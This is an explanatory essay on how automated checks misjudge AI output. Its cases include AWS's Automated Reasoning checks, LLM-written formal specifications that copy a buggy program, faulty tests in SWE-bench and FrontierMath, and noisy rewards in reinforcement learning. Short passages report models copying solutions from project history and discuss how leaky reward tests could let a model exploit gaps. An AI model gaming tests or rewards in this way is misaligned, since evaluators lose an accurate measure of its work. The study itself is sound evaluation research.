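- **INVALID:** they prove that the claim is false.
- **SATISFIABLE:** they prove neither, so the claim could be true or false.
- **IMPOSSIBLE:** the stated facts contradict the rules or each other, or the rules contradict each other.
- **TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS:** the language models disagreed too much about what the text means.

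The solver is good at applying many conditions at once. An and colleagues give the example of a park with a low-season price, a senior discount, a processing fee, prepaid credits and a tax. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough to get in. Two Claude models accepted that answer, but the solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 brings the total to about $35.34. This kind of reasoning is the service's main attraction, but the solver works only with the rules and facts that the language models wrote for it.

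### Four faults in the leave policy

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes what customers see when a rule or a translation is wrong. The table applies these explanations to specific employees. In each case, the employee is full-time and the chatbot has answered that they are eligible for leave.

| Fault | Months actually worked | Correct verdict | Verdict AWS describes |
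|---|---|---|---|
| The rule has no 12-month condition | 3 | INVALID | VALID |
| The rule requires 24 months | 18 | VALID | INVALID |
| One rule grants leave to all full-time staff, and another denies it to anyone in their first year | 3 | INVALID | IMPOSSIBLE |
| The models translate "2 years" as 2 months | 24 | VALID | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS if they disagree, otherwise possibly a wrong VALID, INVALID or SATISFIABLE |

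Customers may notice the last two faults. A customer who receives IMPOSSIBLE for a sensible question has reason to look for a conflict in the rules, but a wrong VALID looks the same as a correct one.

The missing condition also causes correct answers to be rejected. If the chatbot tells someone with three months' service that they don't qualify, the faulty rule makes that answer INVALID. AWS recommends blocking INVALID answers or sending the contradicted rules back to the chatbot so it can rewrite its answer. Here, the rewrite would replace a correct answer with a false promise of leave, which would then pass.

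To repair the rule, AWS suggests either adding the 12-month condition to the rule that grants leave or adding a second rule that denies leave to full-time staff with 12 months of service or less. By the definitions above, if the original rule covers all full-time staff, the customer has to make both changes for the wrong answer to be marked INVALID. After only the first change, the rules neither grant nor deny leave to someone with three months' service, so the verdict is SATISFIABLE. If the customer makes only the second change, the new rule conflicts with the old one and the verdict is IMPOSSIBLE.

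The company's own example also has a problem at the boundary. The document it describes requires "12+ months" of service, but the repaired rule requires `tenureMonths` to be greater than 12. That variable counts complete months, so it records 12 both for an employee with exactly 12 months and for one with 12 months and two weeks. Neither meets the condition until they have completed 13 months, however one reads the original sentence.

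A conflict between rules can stay hidden too. Suppose an employee mentions being full-time but doesn't say how long they have worked there. The two conflicting rules can both hold only if every full-time employee has more than a year's service. Under An and colleagues' definitions, the solver would infer that this employee has more than a year's service, and the answer "yes" would be VALID. AWS says conflicting rules produce IMPOSSIBLE for every request that involves them, so its service may handle this case differently. The service also flags such conflicts in a report when the customer builds the policy.

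The translation fault is harder to find in advance because it depends on how someone words a question. AWS recommends using the variable's description to tell the models to convert years to months. It also compares the models' translations and by default requires all of them to agree. But the models may all make the same mistake, as models did when they chose the same wrong answers on Colombian law. If they all read "2 years" as 2 months, the confidence score is still 1.0, the maximum. Under a rule that denies leave in the first year, the check would then reject the correct "yes" and pass an incorrect "no".

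### What VALID leaves out

A VALID verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they can hand in homework late. If the policy has a variable for whether the student has a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the check might find the claim VALID.

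According to AWS, the service will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts of the text it couldn't translate, and customers should treat such a list as a warning. The customer's software has to act on that warning, because the service only returns findings and doesn't block answers.

The stated facts can also be false. The service takes the employee's 18 months from the conversation without checking a personnel record. VALID therefore means that the answer follows from the rules if the employee has described their situation correctly. That may be enough for a general question about the handbook. Before approving someone's leave, the company should compare the 18 months with its own records, which can also be wrong or outdated.

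### The 99% accuracy claim

AWS launched the service in August 2025, claiming "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its blog post *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). It described the same claim as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Neither announcement explains how AWS measured this accuracy.

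An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. In 377 pairs, the answer was correct. They produced most of the others by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. They ran every pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and used the rules exactly as the software had generated them.

Their main measure, which they call soundness, is the share of all decisions that aren't false acceptances. The table compares the service with language models that judged the answers directly. The last row is a hypothetical check that never accepts anything.

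| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, all three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 99.4% |
| Service, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 98.4% |
| Three model judges, all must agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 98.2% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% | 97.1% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The service rarely accepted a wrong answer, but it failed to accept 85% of the right ones. A check that rejects everything has perfect soundness, so An and colleagues also report how many right answers each method accepts. They argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile in regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do more harm than passing a case to a person. That seems reasonable if the customer has enough people to review those cases.

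A user who sees VALID needs to know how often that verdict is wrong. In this test, the service returned VALID 179 times and was wrong ten times, or 5.6%. The percentage would be lower if the chatbot made fewer mistakes than the test set contained. A reader could easily take the phrase "detecting correct responses" to mean that the service recognises 99% of right answers, but it recognised only 14.9% in this test.

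People can improve the rules considerably. An and colleagues examined Ryanair's refund policy and found it ambiguous in places. For example, it offered a possible refund after a five-hour delay but didn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight could claim one. It also stated near the beginning that passengers who missed a flight that operated weren't entitled to a refund, and listed exceptions later. The software turned the general statement into a rule without the exceptions. As a result, when a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that a refund was due, the software labeled the answer IMPOSSIBLE.

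After several hours of work on the rules, the number of right answers the service accepted rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and the number of wrong answers it accepted fell from two to zero out of 18. With only 18 wrong answers in the test, the actual rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as about 15%. The results may also somewhat overstate the service's accuracy, because only about a third of the test questions were kept out of the revision process.

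AWS now gives customers a report that scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the source document and links each rule to the sentences it came from. This should help people find a tenure condition that is missing from the rules, but it can't show that something is missing from the handbook itself.

### Conditions that nobody wrote

In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (September 2026), Zhang, Huang and Qiu tested what happens when a check has no rule for a defect. Their system, EvidenceNet, checks whether AI agents have finished a job on a computer network, such as rerouting traffic. Each agent controls only part of the network, so none can see the whole result.

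For each job, people list the observations that would show success and name the router that must supply each one. After the agents make their changes, the software collects the observations into a dossier. A fixed gate checks that each observation came from the right router, that nobody has changed the network since, and that the result is as required. A language model also reviews the dossier, but it can't overrule a rejection by the gate.

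The gate worked well on problems that its rules covered. It rejected all 27 test dossiers in which the evidence came from the wrong router, belonged to a different record or was out of date, while a check that tested only whether the contents seemed satisfactory accepted them all.

They then took six sound dossiers and altered each in four ways, making 24 faulty ones. The alterations were:

- an outdated snapshot
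- output from a command that wasn't on the list
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as a router's raw output.

All 24 faulty dossiers passed the gate because its rules didn't mention these defects. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, then reviewed every dossier three times and accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 faulty ones every time. The researchers had also written a small rule-based checker for the four defects, which accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the 24 faulty ones.

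The checker's authors knew which problems they had planted, so its perfect score is unsurprising, and Zhang and colleagues don't present it as a general solution. The gate's results are more informative. It caught every problem its rules described and none of the others, and its output didn't show whether the rules covered a given problem. A builder who tested it only on known problems would have measured a false acceptance rate of zero.

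This experiment found no benefit from the language models' reviews either. The licence example earlier used a model for questions that a fixed rule couldn't answer, and one might hope that a model would also notice problems that nobody had thought to write a rule for. The experiment was small, with four kinds of defect and two lightweight models, so a stronger model might do better. Still, the consistent verdicts show that repeating a model's review may reveal nothing about whether it is right.

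A rule may be easy to write once someone has recognised the defect, but it is harder to notice that the rule is missing. Even the best reviewer can't confirm a condition if nobody set up the software to collect evidence about it.

### Specifications that copy a program's mistakes

Programmers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Writing the specification takes expertise, so researchers have begun using language models to write it. The proof is of little use if the model writes the wrong specification.

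Wang, Chen and colleagues measured this problem in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026). They collected 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. For each program, they gave a language model the code and the contest problem, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked it to write a specification. The verification tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If the specification expressed the contest problem faithfully, an incorrect program should fail.

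| Model writing the specification | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed | Incorrect share of all that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 (15.6%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) | 47% |

Only 4–9% of the incorrect programs passed, but few correct programs did either. With GPT-5.4-mini, more than half of the programs that passed were incorrect, partly because the test set contained nearly two incorrect programs for every correct one. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, between 13% and 39% of those that passed would be incorrect, depending on the model.

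The pass rates are also low partly because the proofs are difficult. Frama-C could prove very little about programs with nested loops, and at most four of the 307 incorrect ones passed with any one model. Programs without branches are much easier to prove things about, and of the 72 incorrect ones, 29 passed with GPT-5.4-mini, 22 with DeepSeek-v4-pro and nine with GPT-5.5. Better proof tools could therefore let more incorrect programs through unless the specifications also improve.

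Wang and colleagues sorted the incorrect programs that passed into two groups. In the smaller group, the specification was too weak to exclude the bug. In the larger group, the model had described what the faulty program did instead of what the problem required. The larger group included 48 of the 83 passes with GPT-5.4-mini, 36 of the 69 with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 27 of the 33 with GPT-5.5. The split is approximate because the researchers used automated tests that agreed only moderately with human judgments, but the total number of passes is unaffected.

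One of their correct programs shows why copying is convenient. The problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond shape that starts as one cell and gains a layer at each step. The program correctly returned 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1 for size *n*. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it put the same formula in the specification, and Frama-C proved the match immediately. When it also saw the problem, it described how the shape grows layer by layer. That specification was closer to the requirement, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the layers added up to the formula, so the correct program failed verification.

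Suppose the programmer had typed *n* + 1 instead of *n* − 1. A specification copied from the program would contain the same mistake, and the proof would succeed just as easily, because it would show only that the program matches the specification copied from it.

The researchers tried to prevent this by having the model work out what the problem required before it saw the program. The model then revised its specification using Frama-C's error messages, and a language model judged when to stop. Across all three models, the share of incorrect programs that received a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. But for GPT-5.5, the revision stage reduced the number of such programs from 256 to 251. When the program is wrong, a failed proof is the correct result, and a model that treats it as an error to fix may change the specification until it matches the bug.

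GPT-5.5 also judged 557 of the programs by a simpler method, reasoning in ordinary language about whether the code solved the problem, without a formal specification. It accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of incorrect ones. If half of all programs were correct, about 7% of those it accepted would be wrong, compared with 13% for the proofs based on GPT-5.5's specifications. The comparison is rough because the two sets of programs differ, and all the specifications came from models with extended reasoning turned off.

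Models seem to preserve a requirement better when there is no faulty program to copy. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 303 C functions that already had verified versions. The models kept the intended behaviour in 92% of the conditions stating what each function needs and what it must deliver. Only 31.4% of the functions passed verification, and most failures occurred because the models lacked detailed knowledge of VeriFast. These failures mainly reject correct programs, as some coding tests do.

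Contest problems are also unusually precise. A company's requirements are usually vaguer and depend on more unstated knowledge, so a model would have to fill more gaps using the program it is supposed to check.

### Bugs in verified software

Experts make similar mistakes without a language model. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct. Distributed systems run on several computers that must stay consistent when messages are lost or machines fail. They are very hard to test, which makes a proof especially valuable.

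Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were in the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the operating system and the network, where the proofs assumed that files and messages would behave in certain ways. The remaining bugs were in the tools that ran the proofs and, in three cases, in the specifications. One specification didn't require the system to carry out each user's request exactly once, although the developers intended it to.

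The researchers found no bugs in what the proofs covered, which is fairly good evidence that the proofs worked. A team that has proved its program correct will therefore probably find more of the remaining errors by examining the specification and the assumptions than by repeating the proof.

### Robodebt

Sometimes the written requirement is wrong, and the software carries it out exactly. This happened on a large scale in the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which used automated data matching and arithmetic, with no AI model.

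From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax office records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a whole year or period of employment. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights. It then recalculated the benefit, and the government demanded repayment of any apparent excess.

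For example, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit for the second half. They report their income correctly, and the tax office has the right total, 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Averaging that total over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

In a simplified example, a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A person with no income is entitled to the full A$600. With an income of A$1,000, the reduction would be 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400, leaving A$200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,200, when the person owes nothing.

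The mistake in this example is using annual income to answer a question about fortnightly income. The inputs and arithmetic are correct, so checking the tax record again would only confirm the A$26,000. Comparing the software with its written instructions would reveal no fault either, because those instructions called for averaging.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. A trial with only steady earners would have found nothing wrong, but the scheme targeted people who were likely to move in and out of work. Tests of a rule therefore have to include people for whom two versions of a requirement give different answers.

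Asking recipients for evidence was supposed to catch such cases, but many of the alleged debts were several years old, and people had to find payslips from former employers to disprove them. The system treated a missing reply as support for its conclusion, much as Texas counties removed voters for not answering a letter.

A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had told officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way didn't fit the law. The government went ahead anyway. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million.

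## Tests and answer keys that mark AI work wrongly

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that developers use to compare AI models. It grades each program a model writes by running tests on it, so the tests serve as the specification. A correct program can fail if the tests require something the task never mentioned, and an incorrect one can pass if they check too little.

The most widely used family of these benchmarks began in 2023 with SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to that code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second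 should pass both before and after the patch, to show that it hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The project's own programmers wrote most of these tests to confirm their own fix. The tests therefore judge other patches by how that fix, the reference solution, interpreted the issue, even where the issue left a choice open. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a tool for building websites. The issue called for a date form to stop crashing when someone enters a very large year. The hidden test also requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. A patch that returned what the user typed, as the form already did with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

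### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that at least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 of these tasks and found that 82 (59.4%) still had material faults.

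- **Overly strict tests (35.5%, or 49 tasks).** In one task from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never gives that name, so a working patch that calls its function something else fails immediately.
- **Tests of unstated features (18.8%, or 26 tasks).** The reference solution for a task from the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues. The model sees only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
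- **Other faults (5.1%, or 7 tasks).**

The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited only the 138 that o3, an older OpenAI model, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. A task with a faulty test is likely to be among those. If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. The share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

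Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University estimated the share of overly strict tasks in the whole benchmark. They showed each task's issue and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged the task only if both judged it overly strict. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23% of the benchmark. These included 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 highest-scoring systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of these systems had solved. A sample of hard tasks therefore gives a much higher fault rate than the full set.

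### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* says that a professional engineer reviewed every problem, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem was solvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

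OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there would add to both figures.

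OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- overly strict tests, which enforce details of one solution
- underspecified prompts, which omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer
- misleading prompts, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests
- low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt. The description asked for one space, but the hidden test expected two.

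Low-coverage tests are the only type that mainly causes false acceptances, and the two reviews disagreed most about them. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) for the agent-assisted review. This may be because the automated process drew on records of failed attempts, which can reveal that a test rejects good patches but not that it accepts bad ones.

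A model can still pass a broken task. The best model had reached 80.3% on the public tasks, although OpenAI counted only 66–73% of them as sound, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. Low test coverage explains part of this. A model may also guess a detail the task leaves out, remember it from training, or find it online.

### Independent checks and the builders' reply

OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so the company has an interest in which ones people trust. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI systems, replaced SWE-Bench Pro in one of its indexes in June, and that OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points as a result, overtaking a version of Anthropic's agent. Artificial Analysis, however, made the change because some models had copied solutions from the projects' history.

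Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, close to the engineers' figure. Their study is only partly independent of OpenAI's work, since one of their two judges is an OpenAI model and they validated the method partly on labels from OpenAI's 2024 review. They also had no tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that they knew to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the judges wrongly flagged its tasks.

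The benchmark's builders presumably had the opposite interest, yet they found faults in even more tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks. Counting later changes to the grading files, the team repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded another 89, together 66% of the total.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
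|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | Right patches fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Right patches fail |
| Grading software or its setup is faulty | 228 | 19 | Right patches fail |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Wrong patches pass |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

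The 66% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because more than half of the changes were fixes to the grading software. Some of those software faults caused good patches to fail. In 44 runs, for example, a model had edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change, so the old software couldn't install the tests. The three categories closest to OpenAI's four (unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests) cover 190 tasks, or 26%, about the same share as OpenAI's agent-assisted review found.

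The repairs also show that some failures were weak evidence about the models' abilities. One task asked for a scan of installed Mac applications, and its tests required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to report "Sample.app". No earlier run had solved it. After the engineers added the missing rule to the instructions, all five systems they tried succeeded. The tests for another task, from the software project flipt, were too lenient. They covered only error cases in a new storage feature, so a patch that never stored or found anything could pass.

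Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. These high scores support the view that faulty tasks had caused many of the earlier failures. However, Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks for an unstated requirement, mostly by adding the missing detail to the instructions, so a model no longer has to work it out.

### Wrong patches that pass

Audits that start from failures reveal little about false acceptances, so researchers look for those by writing extra tests for patches that have already passed. In one such project, *SWE-ABS* (2026), the added tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, or 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). *SWE-Proof* (2026) found a higher share, 26.8%.

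These figures may be somewhat too high, because new tests can also be overly strict. *SWE-Proof* counts a patch as wrong if it fails a new test that the reference solution passes, but the patch and the reference solution may differ on a point that the issue left open. *SWE-ABS* found this problem in its own tests for 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed those tests before its main count.

Aggarwal and Hu also measured the opposite error, in which tests reject correct patches. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the overly strict requirements in the flagged tasks, then retested 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix. The patches came from the 30 highest-scoring systems, and 61% now passed. Some of the passing patches may still be wrong, since almost any loosening lets more patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had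 flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the passing patches they inspected had missed a case related to the reported bug. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches that the original tests wrongly rejected.

### Answer keys in mathematics

A mathematics benchmark usually compares a final answer with a stored one, so it can go wrong in fewer ways than a suite of software tests. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. According to Epoch AI, a script checks each answer, and the answers are large numbers or complicated objects that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing.

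Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark before release. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives an original estimate of 7%. Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The earlier reviewers may have missed so many errors because checking a problem thoroughly can take as long as solving it.

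A wrong answer key fails everyone who solves the problem correctly. It rarely passes a wrong answer, because the solver's mistake would have to produce the same large number as the key's. Correcting the keys should therefore raise scores, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Outsiders can't repeat the audit because only 12 problems are public. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the private problems.

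### Right answers in the wrong form

Even with a correct key, the software that compares answers can make mistakes. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the model's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a checker that rejected 0.028672 because the key was written as 448/15625, although the two are exactly equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* notes that rules can also fail to match equal amounts in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) found that ordinary words in the answer or the key were the main cause of false rejections.

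The counts in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* show that the MATH-500 figures quoted earlier from Gupta and Joshi are shares of all 500 answers, so the error rates among the right answers and among the wrong answers must be higher. If half the answers were right, for example, the rule, with false rejections at 10.4% of all answers, would have rejected 21% of the right ones. The language model, with false acceptances at 33.6% of all answers, would have accepted 67% of the wrong ones. The earlier calculation for layered checks used these shares as error rates, so it understates both kinds of error.

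### From the score to the true share of right solutions

Suppose a share *a* of a model's solutions are right. The tests fail a share *r* of the right solutions, the false rejection rate, and pass a share *f* of the wrong ones, the false acceptance rate. The model's score is then

observed pass rate = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

If 80% of a model's solutions are right, with *r* = 0.20 and *f* = 0.05, its benchmark score is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.65, or 65%.

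Anyone who knows *r* and *f* can work backwards:

*a* = (observed pass rate − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*).

Here that gives (0.65 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.80. The same formula can correct Aggarwal and Hu's estimate for SWE-bench Verified. Their judges missed 11% of the tasks known to be overly strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The flagged share of 23.4% becomes (0.234 − 0.04) / 0.85, or about 23%, because the two errors almost cancel. But Aggarwal and Hu measured those error rates on clear cases, so the correction may not hold for borderline tasks.

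If *r* and *f* are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the scores are too high or too low but still rank the models correctly. That would fit the FrontierMath result. Comparisons become unreliable when the rates differ between models, as in this example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are right | 80% | 75% |
| Right solutions that fail | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 5% | 5% |
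| Score | 65% | 72.5% |
| Score corrected with model A's error rates | 80% | 90% |

Model B is worse but scores higher, and applying the same correction to both scores widens Model B's lead from 7.5 to 10 percentage points. Fixing this requires estimating error rates separately for each model by examining a sample of its solutions.

Memory is one reason *r* can differ. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from Django's release history. A model that had never seen the project could write an equally good patch and fail the tests. Aggarwal and Hu's retest also suggests that the rates differ. Counting every patch that passed the loosened tests would add between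 33 and 60 tasks to each system's total and change the rank of 28 of the 30 systems.

The two studies of SWE-bench Verified also allow a rough estimate of how often its tests fail correct patches and pass wrong ones. The 11,041 passing patches came from 30 systems, so on average each system passed 368 of the 500 tasks and failed 132. About 73 of the passes were wrong, going by the added tests. Based on Aggarwal and Hu's median gain, up to 45 of the failures may have been correct. If all 45 were, the tests failed 13% of the 340 correct patches and passed 46% of the 160 wrong ones. Even if none were, the tests passed 36% of the wrong patches.

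This estimate combines two studies that may have used different sets of systems, and it depends on the added tests being fair. Still, it puts *f* far above the 5% in the example. Coding agents often run their own tests before submitting a patch, so their wrong patches probably tend to be plausible. By this estimate, the average system correctly solved 59% to 68% of tasks, below its score of 74%. SWE-bench Verified may therefore have overstated these systems' accuracy overall, even though most of the criticism in 2026 was about overly strict tests.

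### Wrong marks as training rewards

Developers use the same kinds of tests and answer keys to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a task and a checker marks each one. Training then makes attempts with above-average marks more likely.

If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, a right attempt scores 1 − *r* on average and a wrong attempt scores *f*. The difference, 1 − *r* − *f*, also appears in the correction formula, and Gupta and Joshi show that it scales the training signal. With *r* at 0.20 and *f* at 0.05, the model receives 75% of the signal that a perfect checker would give. If the difference is zero, right and wrong attempts score the same on average, and if it is negative, wrong attempts score higher.

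*Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that errors mostly slowed training as long as this quantity stayed positive. At zero or below, more training brought no improvement or made the model worse. Among checkers with the same value, those with many false acceptances often did more damage than those with many false rejections.

Much of the research on this question uses random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped test results at random while training models to write code, with new errors each time a model encountered a task, then evaluated the trained models with the original tests. Such errors average out over many attempts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a finding that training tolerates random error rates of up to 15% with little loss of performance.

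Errors in real tests don't average out in this way, because a test that overlooks a case passes the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* therefore compared training on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with and without the natural gaps in its tests. The researchers published their plan before running the experiment. Models improved in both conditions, and the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat throughout training. This is mildly reassuring, though a stronger model working on longer tasks might find more gaps to exploit.

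If a checker rejects every attempt at a task, including correct ones, the model learns nothing from that task because no attempt scores above average. If it rejects only the correct answers that contain words, training pushes the model towards other wordings. This wastes effort but does less harm than rewarding wrong answers. *TinyV* adds a small language model to recheck the answers a rule rejects, and reports that this makes training more effective.

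A test that contradicts its task's instructions is worse. Suppose a developer trained a model on the task that asked for one space and tested for two. One-space answers would fail and two-space answers would pass, so 1 − *r* − *f* would be −1 for that task. If a tenth of the training tasks were like this and the rest had perfect tests, the average would still be 0.8, which looks good. Correcting the marks with average error rates wouldn't help, because the two-space answer would still earn more than the one-space answer.

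## Testing the rules before relying on them

Nobody can prove that a rule matches what people wanted, because a proof compares two precise statements and an unwritten intention isn't one. Writing the intention down precisely produces another specification, which could also be wrong. Builders therefore have to test a rule on examples that people can judge.

Suppose an assistant has to sort a list of numbers, and the rule for checking the output requires only that no item is larger than the one after it. For the input 3, 1, 2, the rule accepts 1, 2, 3. It also accepts an empty list for any input, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The rule should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

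That condition is easy to get wrong too. The software has to count repeats, because if it checks only that the same numbers appear in both lists, the list 1, 2 passes as the sorted version of 2, 1, 2.

### Known right and wrong answers

The table applies four versions of the rule to two right answers and two wrong ones.

| Version of the rule | 3, 1, 2 → 1, 2, 3 (right) | 3, 1, 2 → empty list (wrong) | 2, 1, 2 → 1, 2 (wrong) | 2, 1, 2 → 1, 2, 2 (right) |
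|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | Accepts | Accepts (error) | Accepts (error) | Accepts |
| Sorted, same numbers, repeats ignored | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts (error) | Accepts |
| Sorted, same numbers, repeats counted | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Each item smaller than the next, repeats counted | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects (error) |

All four versions accept 1, 2, 3, so a builder who tried only that example would approve any of them. A builder can find rules that are too loose by testing them on wrong answers, and rules that are too strict by testing them on unusual right answers.

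In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters to test specifications on wrong answers as well as right ones. They had language models write specifications for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, then turned each specification into code and ran it on cases known to be right or wrong. Many of the wrong cases came from contestants, who earn credit by finding inputs that break their rivals' programs. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every right case on 77% of the problems, but they also rejected every wrong case on only 58%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82% and 78%.

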